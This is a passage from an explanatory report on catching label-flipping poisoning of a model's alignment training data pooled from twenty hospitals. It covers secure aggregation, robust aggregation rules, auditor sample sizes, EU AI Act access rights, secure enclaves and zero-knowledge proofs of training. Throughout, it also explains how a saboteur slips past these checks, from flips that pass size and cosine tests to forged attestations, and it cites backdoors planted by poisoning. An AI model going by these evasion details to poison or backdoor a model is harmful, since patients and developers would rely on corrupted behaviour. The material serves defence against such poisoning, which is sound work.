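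If a committee member receives a bad share, the member can prove this to the server, which removes the cheating participant and continues, whereas some earlier systems had to abandon the whole sum. Armadillo always takes three rounds of messages, while the closest earlier system, ACORN-robust, needs between 9 and 13 for a thousand participants. Ma and colleagues report that Armadillo computes a sum up to 8.9 times as fast, although each participant does about 1.6 times as much computing. They assume the server is honest but curious.

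Armadillo is not ready for alignment training. Ma and colleagues tested it on updates of up to about 16,000 numbers and say that large language models are out of scope. The adapters in Tao and colleagues' experiments have 3.41 million numbers, about 200 times as many. The tested version also uses a committee of 512 members, which is too many for twenty hospitals to provide. Gu and colleagues' design suits a small group better, if the hospitals can find two organisations that they trust not to collude.

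Even a perfect proof of an update's size reveals nothing about the labels behind it. In the first step of DPO training, the model is still identical to the starting model, so every label has the same weight, and flipping a label exactly reverses its contribution to the update. If a hospital flips 8% of its labels at random, its update becomes about 16% shorter, while flipping all of them reverses the update's direction without changing its length. Both altered updates would pass any size limit that the honest update passes. The induced refusals would probably pass as well, given how little they changed the model.

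### Robust rules on hidden updates

A stricter repair applies one of the robust rules to updates that the server can't read. Some forms of encryption let a server run any computation on encrypted data, but according to Fan and colleagues they require at least 85 times as much computation as encryption that only allows addition. Their system, ByzSFL, therefore uses addition-only encryption and has each participant do the harder step of computing its own FLTrust weight. Each participant also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the weight correctly from the update it encrypted. The server checks the proofs and forms the weighted sum. Fan and colleagues report that this is about 100 times as fast as earlier ways of combining robust rules with encryption.

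The proof shows that a participant applied the rule correctly, but not what the rule can detect. Ye, Tao and their colleagues did not include FLTrust in their comparison of rules. In the DPO example, FLTrust would give a weight of zero to a hospital that flipped every label, because the hospital's update would point opposite to an honest one. Randomly flipping 8% of labels changes the update's length but not its direction, so the weight would stay the same.

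Coordinated flips do change the direction, but only slightly. Suppose that the 8% push at right angles to the honest labels and, on average, just as hard. The cosine between the poisoned update and the honest one is then

0.92 / √(0.92² + 0.08²) = 0.996

Coordinated labels all pull in the same direction, while honest labels partly cancel out. Even if this gave the coordinated labels five times as much influence, the cosine would still be 0.92. An honest hospital with an unusual mix of patients could easily score lower. Jiang and colleagues describe distinguishing poisoning from genuine differences in preference as an open problem.

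The trusted update is another weakness. The developer needs suitable preference pairs of its own to compute it. Each hospital has to know the trusted update to calculate its weight, so an attacker can adjust its own update until it aligns well with the trusted one.

### Adding up smaller groups

The hospitals could also give up a little privacy by splitting into several groups and revealing each group's sum. The table shows what the developer would see for the group that contains the affected hospital. The last two columns give the rise in the disagreement rate divided by its standard deviation. The first of these includes only variation from chance, and the second also assumes that honest hospitals' rates vary by two points.

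| Hospitals per group | Group's disagreement rate | Rise relative to chance | Rise relative to chance and honest variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.2% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 25.4% | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 25.8% | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 27.0% | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 29.0% | 9.2 | 2.0 |

Groups of five would be small enough to expose the flips if the hospitals were otherwise alike. Hospitals realistically differ, though, so even one hospital's own rate is only weak evidence, and a sum over five is almost none. The developer could also apply a robust rule to the groups' updates, such as taking the median of four groups, but two malicious hospitals in different groups would corrupt half of the groups.

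Smaller groups protect their members less. In a group of five, four hospitals that pool their numbers can subtract them from the published sum and recover the fifth's. In a group of two, each hospital can work out the other's number on its own.

Overlapping groups can narrow the search without being very small. If the hospitals are arranged in a grid of four rows and five columns, and the developer learns the total for each row and column, the affected hospital should be where the row and column with the highest totals cross. These nine totals don't determine any single hospital's count. Repeating this with new arrangements would locate the hospital more reliably, but twenty independent totals over the same pairs would let the developer calculate every hospital's count.

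## Outside auditors and secure enclaves

A high disagreement rate may come from flipped labels or from unusual patients, and the surest way to find out is to read some of the pairs. The developer isn't allowed to read them, but a hospital can sometimes let an outside auditor do so. If no outsider is allowed to read the data, the hospital can run part of the audit in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where a program can process records without revealing them, even to the machine's owner.

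### How many pairs to read

If a share p of the pairs is bad and the auditor reads n pairs at random, the chance of seeing only good ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the sample size for a 95% chance of meeting at least one bad pair:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At the affected hospital in the twenty-hospital example, p is 8%, so 36 pairs are enough. In a sample from the whole pool, where p is 0.4%, the auditor needs 748 pairs. An auditor who recognises only half of the flips needs about twice as many. The table also covers 250 and 50 flips, roughly the numbers of bad examples that planted backdoors in Souly and colleagues' pretraining and fine-tuning experiments, respectively.

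| Flips, all at one hospital | Sample at that hospital | If the auditor recognises half | Sample from the pool | If the auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 36 | 74 | 748 | 1,497 |
| 250 | 119 | 239 | 2,396 | 4,792 |
| 50 | 598 | 1,197 | 11,982 | 23,965 |

The auditor doesn't know in advance which hospital to visit, so they have to read 36 pairs at each of the twenty. That comes to 720 pairs, or 24 hours at two minutes a pair. Catching 50 flips in the same way would take about 400 hours. If a sample of n pairs has no bad labels, the auditor can be 95% confident that the share of recognisable flips is below about 3/n. After 100 clean pairs, that limit is 3%.

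These numbers are optimistic, because a flipped label often looks like an honest difference of opinion. Two of the ClinAlign physicians would differ on about 30% of pairs. An auditor who differed from the hospital's physicians that often would dispute about 12 of 36 pairs at the affected hospital, compared with about 11 at an honest one. Only two of the 12 would be flips. Even an auditor who knew the exact dispute rate at honest hospitals would have to read about 1,300 pairs at the affected hospital to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference from the rate alone, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

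An auditor on site can do better by asking the physician who gave a disputed label to recheck it and withdraw it if it was a mistake. A saboteur would defend a flipped label, but the auditor can also see who gave each label and check more of that person's pairs. If someone flipped 800 of the 1,000 pairs they labeled, five more of their pairs would contain about four flips.

A checking model can reduce the number of pairs an auditor has to read. At the affected hospital, 600 of the 2,900 pairs that the model disputes are flips, so reading 13 disputed pairs gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one flip as reading 36 pairs at random. However, an auditor who reads only disputed pairs will never see the 200 flips that the model accepts, and a saboteur who knew the model could use only flips that it would accept. Reading some of both the disputed and accepted pairs is therefore safer.

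### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Clinical trials have long relied on outside monitors to compare trial data with patients' medical records, which patients allow by signing a consent form when they join. Patients whose messages to a doctor end up in preference pairs have usually signed no such form, so the hospital needs another legal basis for letting someone read the messages.

Under the GDPR, the simplest arrangement is usually for the hospital to hire the auditor as its "processor", a contractor who may handle personal data only on the hospital's instructions and must keep it confidential. US privacy law allows a similar arrangement. The drawback is that the auditor then works for the organisation it is auditing.

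The developer can limit this problem by agreeing on the instructions with the hospital beforehand. The most important instruction is for the auditor to draw the sample from a dataset that the hospital can no longer change, using random numbers that the hospital can't predict. If the hospital chose the 36 pairs, it could choose good ones.

The two sides also have to agree on what the auditor may report. A useful report would include at least the sample size, the number of labels the auditor disputed, the number the physicians withdrew, and whether the withdrawn labels came from the same person or shared some wording. The list of bad pairs can stay at the hospital, which removes those pairs from the data. The hospital may want to check the report for details that identify a patient, but it shouldn't be able to change the numbers.

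In European product regulation, a company seeking approval typically pays a notified body, a private or public organisation authorised by a government, to check its product. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, part of the EU's AI Act, a developer applies to a notified body of its choice, which gives that body a commercial reason to be lenient. The annex contains some safeguards. The developer must declare that it hasn't made the same application elsewhere, and the notified body must carry out its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the developer's. If a system fails because of its training data, the notified body must give its reasons, and the developer must retrain the system before applying again.

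Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, also favour having AI developers pay for audits, because regulators are short of resources. This creates less of a conflict of interest with hidden training data than in product approval. A developer that pays for an audit of a hospital's labels has good reason to want the faults found, since they would damage its model. The conflict returns when a regulator relies on the same audit to decide whether the developer may sell the model.

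### What European law lets outsiders see

The AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many AI medical devices and software for emergency triage. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires their training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Developers must manage how people label and clean the data, and examine it for biases and gaps. Several datasets may meet the standard in combination, so the pool from twenty hospitals could be representative even if no single hospital's data is. The article sets no maximum error rate, so it is unclear whether flipping 0.4% of the labels would breach it.

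National market surveillance authorities enforce these rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, developers must give them full access to training data where they need it for their work, remotely if appropriate, and the authorities must keep what they learn confidential. Notified bodies have a similar right under Annex VII. In *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, expects its members to examine manufacturers' datasets and, if necessary, run extra tests on independent data.

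Both rights depend on the developer being able to provide access. A developer who can't read a hospital's preference pairs can't open them to an inspector either, and Article 74 doesn't provide for this. The developer could address the problem by contractually requiring each hospital to admit an authority or a notified body. Remote access would work well here, since the records could stay where they are.

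The quality duties in Article 10 don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to delay them, partly because the technical standards and the national systems for assessing products were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay covers the chapter that contains Article 10, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 74 is in a different chapter, so the authorities may already have their right of access, but they can't enforce the quality duties yet.

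The same regulation widened a permission to use sensitive data, including health records, to find and correct bias. Developers of systems that aren't high-risk may now use it too, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. This won't help much with hidden preference pairs, because the permission doesn't oblige a hospital to share anything and doesn't cover checks for careless labeling or sabotage.

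The European Health Data Space, created by a separate EU regulation in 2025, may do more. From March 2029, hospitals and other holders will have to make many kinds of health data available for approved purposes, including training and testing AI. Users will need a permit from a national body and will work in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which they may take only anonymised results. A developer with a permit could therefore study health records, usually without patients' names, but wouldn't be allowed to copy them. However, the regulation's list of data types doesn't mention preference pairs. European data-protection authorities also hold that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so the developer might not be able to take its trained model out.

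The regulation also introduces a data quality and utility label, which will be compulsory for datasets collected with public funding. It covers properties such as completeness, accuracy, population coverage and the holder's procedures for finding bias. The national body can revoke an inaccurate label. The quality label should help developers spot unrepresentative data before they request a permit. It will do little against flipped labels in the data unless someone reads a sample of them, because the data holder provides the description.

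### The audits agreed at the White House

In the United States, companies have agreed to outside audits without a law requiring them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement from September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They set no deadline for finishing the audits.

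None of the five commitments that Stan lists mentions training data. Besides the outside audits, they concern an internal team to monitor model safety, a plan for technical safety controls, minimum standards for those controls, and a board meeting to review compliance. An auditor could still ask about training data, but one hired by a developer has no right to enter a hospital. As they stand, these audits would cover hidden preference pairs only if the hospitals agreed.

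### How an enclave shows what it is running

An enclave can replace the human reader for checks that a program can do. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave keeps data secret. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.

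The hospital also needs to know that the program inside won't send its records out, and the developer needs to know that nobody has altered the program to report fewer faults. They can establish both in three steps:

- Measurement takes place as the computer loads the software. For each layer, from the firmware up to the audit program, the computer calculates a hash, a short value that changes if anyone changes even one character of the code.
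- Attestation is a statement of these hashes that the chip signs. The statement also includes a public key that the enclave has just created. Anyone who encrypts data with that key knows that only this enclave can read it.
- Reproducible builds give the hashes a meaning. A hash alone shows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, anyone can compile it, calculate the hash and compare.

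*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes what to check in an attestation. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, and the hashes must match the approved software. The attestation must also contain a random number the person checking it has just sent, so that no one can present an old attestation from before a change to the program.

In the twenty-hospital example, an audit in an enclave could work as follows:

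1. The developer and the hospitals agree on an audit program and on what it may release, such as a pass or fail for each hospital. Each of them compiles the program and notes the hash, or asks an auditor to do it.
2. Someone starts the enclave, and every party checks its attestation.
3. Each hospital encrypts its 10,000 pairs for the enclave and sends them in. The developer does the same with its checking model.
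4. The program runs and releases the agreed result, with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the program, the model and the datasets. The enclave then shuts down and its temporary key disappears.

A secure enclave allows many of the checks that secure aggregation prevents. The program inside it can compare individual hospitals, examine individual annotators or apply a robust rule to each hospital's update, while the developer sees only the final result. Like multi-party computation, the enclave also hides the developer's checking model from a saboteur, but it avoids the heavy computation because the processor works on unencrypted data inside the enclave.

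Flaws in the program can still undo the protection. Attestation only shows which code is running, so it will succeed even if that code copies records to the outside. Trask and colleagues point out that the operating system also needs changes, such as disabling remote logins, so that an administrator can't alter the software after attestation. Users must also trust the manufacturer's lowest-level code, which is secret and which nobody else can compile.

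### Pilots with secret test questions

Schnabl and colleagues built a working version of such a system to test finished AI models. An auditor's questions and a company's model go into an enclave, which publishes the score and a signed statement in a public log. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested. In their pilot, they ran 500 questions from each of three standard tests on Llama 3.1 8B, using Amazon's enclaves.

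Those enclaves run on ordinary processors (CPUs), not the graphics chips (GPUs) that usually run language models, so the researchers had to compress the model. The table compares the enclave with the same number of CPU cores outside an enclave and with a GPU running the uncompressed model. A token is a word or part of a word.

| | Enclave | CPU, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
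| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about a tenth, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Using CPUs instead of a GPU raised the cost far more. At these prices, running the model in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give a figure of 21.7, but that compares the GPU with a CPU without an enclave.

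As a rough example, suppose that each preference pair contains 1,000 tokens, so a hospital's 10,000 pairs contain 10 million. At the enclave's speed, the checking model would take about two months to process them and cost $580, while a GPU would take about 14 hours and cost $12. The main obstacle is therefore speed rather than cost. The enclave's real time would probably be shorter, because models read text faster than they write it, and several enclaves could share the work.

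Newer enclaves include a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected these to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times that of ordinary GPU use. Trask and colleagues cite a figure of less than 5% extra computation, but it comes from Nvidia, which makes the chips.

The MedPerf platform tests AI models on patient data that never leaves the hospital. The hospital runs the model and shares the scores. MedPerf is a project of MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI tests. Trask and colleagues report that MLCommons has since used it to test encrypted medical-imaging models inside one of Google's enclaves. The enclave keeps the model secret from the hospital and the patients' data secret from the model's owner. MedPerf is the closest of these projects to the twenty-hospital example, but it measures how well a model performs on the data, not whether the data is sound.

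Trask and colleagues' test, from November 2026, was the first to protect both a company's commercial model and another organisation's secret questions. A 2024 pilot with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic had used only the small, public model GPT-2 and five rows of data. For the 2026 test, Google loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave with an Nvidia GPU. The questions, about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, came from a reserve set of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark that no model had processed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own secret questions.

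Each side also wanted to hide some of its code, which makes it harder for the other side to check that the code is safe. The researchers' solution lets each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The program runs only after both sides approve it.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of this design in three ways. Gemini's software includes proprietary functions that the team couldn't replace in time, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders also can't compile an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because the process uses private signing keys. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

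The last gap matters most, because the test was meant to hide MLCommons' questions from Google. Google owned the model, ran the data centre and confirmed that the enclave was genuine. The pilot shows that two organisations can carry out such a test, but MLCommons and AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. A developer would need both with each of the twenty hospitals, though the same contract and program might work for all of them.

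### When the audited party owns the machine

Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe unless the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer work together against the user. Three attacks published in 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, show that the operator may be able to compromise an enclave alone. They let someone with physical access to a server read data inside enclaves or obtain the keys that sign attestations, using equipment that costs less than about $1,000. A person with such a key can sign a convincing attestation for a program that never ran in an enclave. Together, the attacks affect enclaves on both Intel and AMD processors. TEE.fail works on the type of Intel enclave used in the Gemini test, and the researchers also used it to undermine the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs.

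Intel and AMD replied that these protections aren't meant to stop attacks by people with physical access to the hardware, which leaves their customers to guard the machines. Nvidia also pointed to physical security. Relying on physical security may be acceptable in a large cloud data centre, where a customer who rents an enclave never gets near the server. In an audit of training data, however, the party under audit may own the machine and so have physical access to it.

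If the hospital owns the server, the patients' data is as safe as before, but a malicious hospital could forge the result. If the developer owns it, the developer can trust the result but might be able to read the records, which the hospital can't accept. The obvious compromise is a cloud company that both sides trust. It also helps to have the company sign the attestation, because its signature can show that the server is in a guarded building rather than at the hospital.

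Even an enclave on the hospital's own server offers some protection. The employee who flipped the 800 labels probably can't get into the server room, and neither can most of the people who might want to make a bad report look better, so an enclave would stop them from altering the program or its result. It fails only against an institution or technician willing to tamper with the hardware.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that a developer can rely on whichever one it trusts. A forger would then have to break all of them. But a hospital would have to load its records into every enclave, and a flaw in any one could expose the records. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call for research into chips that resist tampering by well-funded attackers, including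 governments.

### From test questions to training data

All these pilots protected evaluation data, which is used to test a finished model, and none examined training data. A hospital could use the same enclaves for its preference pairs, but the audit would differ in several ways.

An audit of preference pairs differs from a test like the one of Gemini because the secret data comes from the party under audit, not from evaluators who have every reason to supply the right data. The result is also more complicated than the few scores a model test needs. A developer who learns that a hospital has failed will want to know why, and each additional detail reveals more about the patients.

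One way to deal with this is to combine the enclave with a human reader. The enclave would run the checking model on all 10,000 pairs, then pick some disputed pairs and some random ones to show only to the auditor. The auditor would see perhaps 50 pairs, and the hospital couldn't influence which ones. Nobody in these pilots tried this, but it requires no new technology.

The developer could also move the training into the enclave, so that the audit and the training use the same copy of the data. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes this as often impractical for large models on CPU enclaves, the most widely available kind. The paper proposes keeping only the most sensitive parts of the process in the enclave, including the model and the random noise that protects privacy. An ordinary GPU does the heavy computing, and the enclave repeats a random selection of the GPU's work to catch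 errors or cheating. But the GPU needs access to the training examples, so someone the hospital trusts would have to run it.

If training happens outside the enclave, even perfect hardware can't stop a malicious hospital from loading only its 9,200 correct pairs into the enclave and then training on all 10,000.

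## Proving that the audited data is the data used in training

A hospital can have one file audited and train on another without breaking any cryptography, because nothing connects the two files. An honest hospital can do this by accident if it exports its records again after the audit and someone has edited the database since the first export. To rule this out, the hospital has to commit to a fixed version of its dataset before the audit, and someone then has to show that training used that version. The commitment takes little computation, but showing that training used the data takes a lot, and some of the systems proposed for this prove less than they seem to.

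### Fixing the dataset with a hash tree

A commitment is a short value that fixes a dataset without revealing it. Hospitals could use a hash tree, which takes three steps to build:

1. The hospital hashes each preference pair together with a fresh random number. The hash covers the prompt, both responses, the label and details such as who gave the label.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes two at a time and hashes each result, which halves their number.
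3. It repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. The root is the commitment.

Combining the hashes of 10,000 pairs into a single root takes 14 rounds. Changing a single label changes the root. If an auditor asks for pair number 3,061, the hospital reveals that pair, its random number and the 14 neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, and the auditor recalculates the root. The random number is necessary because a label has only two possible values. Without it, anyone who knew the text of a pair could hash both versions and see which one matched.

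The hospital has to hand over the root before it learns which pairs the auditor will read, or it could correct those pairs first. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, suggest that before training starts, an outside registry record the dataset's root and hashes of the starting model and the training plan. The plan includes the code that cleans the data, since a filter that runs after the audit would change what the model learns from. The registry also stops the hospital from showing one root to the auditor and another to the developer.

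If the audit runs in an enclave, the program can calculate the root from the pairs it loads and include that root in the signed result. In the twenty-hospital example, if the affected hospital commits to all 10,000 pairs, the audit covers the flipped labels. If it commits to only the 9,200 correct pairs, it would have to leave the flipped pairs out of training to prove that training used the committed data.

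### Proving every training step

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In a proof of training, the statement is that an agreed procedure, run on the committed dataset, produced the committed model. *ZKBoost* (2026), which develops such proofs for decision-tree models, requires that anyone who can produce a valid proof know a dataset and a model that fit this description.

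The prover, here the hospital that trains the model, writes the computation as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime, then combines these equations into polynomials that are identical only if every equation holds. The verifier picks a random point, and the prover shows that the polynomials agree there. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at at most d points, so with about 2^254 points to choose from, a false statement has practically no chance of passing. Checking is fast, but the prover has to process every operation in the training run.

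Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite Kaizen, a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. They consider the approach impractical for large language models with current techniques. At Kaizen's speed, proving a single pass over one hospital's 10,000 pairs, in 157 batches of 64, would take 39 hours, and a language model would take far longer. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, proofs of differentially private training can require more than 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training, even for models with only 10 million parameters.

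Akgül and colleagues reduce the work by training only an adapter and proving only that training. The proof for each step shows that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the new weights followed from the old ones according to the plan. It also contains hashes of the model before and after the step, so the trainer can't skip or reorder steps. The system merges these proofs into one of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in 181 milliseconds.

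The proof can also show that the trainer kept to a quota. In one test, the trainer could use at most 600 examples tagged "medical" in each pass through the data, and the proof confirmed that it had kept to this limit, without revealing which examples it had used. A developer could use quotas to check that no specialty dominates the training. But the proof only counts tags, so it can't show that the tags are correct.

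On a server with four graphics chips, proving one training step took 16.8 seconds with a small adapter and 31.2 seconds with one twice the size. The larger of the two main datasets had 200,000 demonstrations, the same as the number of pairs in the invented pool. At 64 examples per step, proving one pass through that many examples would take about 15 hours with the smaller adapter and 27 hours with the larger one. The proofs also require rounded arithmetic, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 2 to 3%.

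These timings are surprisingly short. Liang and colleagues needed 41 to 59 seconds just to prove that models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters had processed 512 tokens correctly. A training step on 64 examples of 2,048 tokens involves 256 times as many tokens, and the proof must also cover the gradients. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile unless Akgül and colleagues used a tiny base model, and they don't name the model or give its size. They also don't report how long a step takes without a proof, so the overhead is unknown. They outline how to extend their system to DPO, but they tested it only on demonstrations.

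Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by leaving training out of the proof. The trainer commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the trainer proves what score the model gets on it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and this time doesn't depend on how long training lasted. Committing first prevents the trainer from tuning the model to the test, but the proof doesn't show which data the trainer used.

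### Linking a model to a signed dataset

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, try to link a model to its data without proving the training steps. An authority, such as a hospital, builds a hash tree over a dataset and signs the root together with a description of the data. A company fine-tunes a model on the dataset and subtracts the old weights from the new ones to get the change in each layer, ΔW. It also derives a list of random-looking numbers, v, from secrets behind its commitments to the signature and the description. It then calculates a fingerprint for each layer:

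B = ΔW[1]·v[1] + ΔW[2]·v[2] + … + ΔW[d]·v[d]

A zero-knowledge proof shows that the signature is valid, that the company calculated B correctly and that ΔW is the difference between the two models.

None of these statements shows that the model was trained on the signed data. A company could get a signature for a clean dataset, train on something else, and calculate ΔW and B from the resulting model. The signature would be valid and the arithmetic correct, so the proof would pass. Namazi and colleagues say their method binds the model to the signed data, but the definition of forgery in their security proof covers only descriptions the authority never signed. They suggest adding a proof-of-training system such as Kaizen, which would bring back most of the computation their method avoids.

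The timings are also unclear. Namazi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 800 biomedical questions. They report proving times on a laptop of 0.84 seconds for 8 layers and 1.45 seconds for 32, but their comparison with other systems lists 122 seconds. One benchmark covers only 800,000 parameters, and its timings for one, two and three datasets are identical to those for 8, 16 and 32 layers.

### Rechecking some of the steps

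Trusted hardware can provide weaker evidence with much less computation. In the design from *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, the graphics chip must submit the result of each training step before the enclave randomly determines whether to recheck that step. Rechecking 10% of the steps added 4.4 to 14.9% to the training time of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two small language models. Training entirely inside the enclave would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the graphics chip.

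If a trainer forges M steps, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9^M, or 99.5% for 50 steps. The system tolerates fewer than 50 forged steps because its experiments concern a trainer who wants to avoid the privacy noise and get a more accurate model, and forging 50 steps improved accuracy or text quality by less than a point on most tasks.

A saboteur may need fewer steps, because the 800 flipped pairs fit into 13 batches of 64. If the affected hospital trained on its clean, committed pairs in every step except those 13, it would escape detection 25% of the time. Rechecking 15% of the steps would lower that chance to 12%, but rechecking that many added 12 to 30% overhead in the experiments. The privacy noise might weaken such an attack, but the experiments didn't include backdoors.

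The certificate covers how the trainer ran the training. To tie it to an audit, the enclave would also have to check every pair it reloads against the hospital's root, which takes only about 14 hashes per pair.

### Proving a property of the data

Sometimes a developer only needs to know that the training data has a certain property, such as a balanced mix of patients. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways for a trainer to show this to a verifier, such as a customer or regulator. The paper calls this property attestation, although the process doesn't require the signed hardware statements that enclaves use.

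The least resource-intensive method infers the property from the model's weights. The verifier needs its own data from the same population, from which it draws many training sets with different shares of, say, women. It trains 1,000 small models on these sets, then trains a classifier to recognise from a model's first-layer weights whether the share was close to the required value. It then applies the classifier to the trainer's model.

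Duddu and colleagues tested this on models that estimate age from hand X-rays, predict income from census records or sort papers by subject using citations. The verifier can make the classifier stricter or more lenient. The table shows how often the classifier rejects data that qualifies when it is set to accept 5% of data that doesn't qualify, and how often it accepts data that doesn't qualify when it is set to reject 5% of data that does.

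| Required property | Wrongly rejected, at 5% false acceptance | Wrongly accepted, at 5% false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 20% female | 4% | 4% |
| X-rays, 50% female | 47% | 35% |
| Census, 0% female | 0% | 0% |
| Census, 20% female | 30% | 28% |
| Census, 50% female | 87% | 77% |
| Census, 70% white | 95% | 64% |

The method works for extreme shares but fails for balanced ones, which regulators are most likely to ask for. For most of these values, the classifier only had to determine whether the share was within ten percentage points of the target. The affected hospital's disagreement rate is just four percentage points higher than the other hospitals'.

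A trainer can also cheat by slightly altering the first layer and retraining the other layers to restore accuracy. The classifier accepted all of these altered models in every citation test and most X-ray tests. When its training included altered models, it accepted none in the citation tests but still accepted up to 35% in some census tests.

The second method computes the property under encryption. The trainer splits its data and the model's starting weights into secret shares and sends them to two servers run by independent companies. The servers check the property, train the model on the same shares and send the verifier both results. The method never wrongly accepts or rejects the data as long as the servers follow the protocol and don't collude. The servers run the protocol in the trainer's place because, in a protocol that needs little computation, a trainer that took part directly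 could change its share of the result and turn a fail into a pass.

Checking the property required only 0.01 gigabytes of communication. Training under encryption took 18 to 35 minutes and required 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of communication, depending on the dataset. Almost all of the overhead therefore comes from showing that the model was trained on the data the servers checked.

The hybrid method begins with the classifier and uses encryption for doubtful cases. A verifier can set the false acceptance rate at 5% and let rejected trainers appeal to the encrypted method. Every trainer with qualifying data can pass, but so will 5% of those without it. Alternatively, the verifier can set the false rejection rate at 5%, allow no appeals, and recheck a random selection of the accepted trainers under encryption. Rechecking more trainers leaves fewer false acceptances.

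The hybrid's savings depend on the classifier. For X-rays with 20% female patients, only 4% of qualified trainers would need to appeal. For a census dataset with equal numbers of men and women, 87% would, so the hybrid would save little compared with using encryption for everyone.

All of these models are small classifiers. The census network has three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, but even an adapter for a language model can have millions of weights. The classifier method would also require fine-tuning a language model about 1,000 times, but the verifier could reuse the results for every hospital.

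### Different data, same model

Different datasets can produce exactly the same model, because a training step uses only the average gradient of a batch. If two pairs push a weight by 2 and 6, and two others push it by 3 and 5, the average is 4 and the new weight is the same in both cases. Kusaka and colleagues relied on a similar fact when they removed flips from a poisoning attack without changing the reward model.

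This is a serious problem for proof of learning, an older approach in which the trainer saves intermediate versions of the model and a record of the batches, and a verifier repeats some of the training steps. A dishonest trainer could search afterwards for harmless batches that lead from one saved version to the next. The match needn't be exact, because the verifier has to allow for rounding differences between chips. Duddu and colleagues cite two papers showing that trainers can evade such schemes.

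Committing to the data and the training plan beforehand makes this search much harder. If a random seed that the trainer doesn't control also determines the batches, the trainer can't choose a convenient combination later. Akgül and colleagues' method supports such a seed. It also has a private mode that hides which examples are in each batch and adds about 6% to the proving time.

An exact match would be harmless to a developer who cares only about quality, because identical weights behave identically, whichever data produced them. The objection matters more to a patient who wants to know whether a model was trained on their records.

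Approximate matches are more dangerous because a trainer can hide a small manipulation within the rounding allowance at every step. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* warns that these manipulations can add up without limit, so its enclave keeps a running total of discrepancies and stops training if the total gets too high. Akgül and colleagues report that attempts to exploit their allowances failed, but the limits they describe apply to each step separately.

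### Valid proofs about wrong labels

If the affected hospital commits to all 10,000 pairs, including the 800 flipped ones, and trains as agreed, its proof of training will be valid. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that research on these proofs generally assumes an authenticated dataset. Attacks that forge the data before it is committed are outside its scope, and the employee's label flipping was an attack of this kind. A valid proof can show which data the hospital used, or that the data has a stated property, but not that the physicians' labels are correct.

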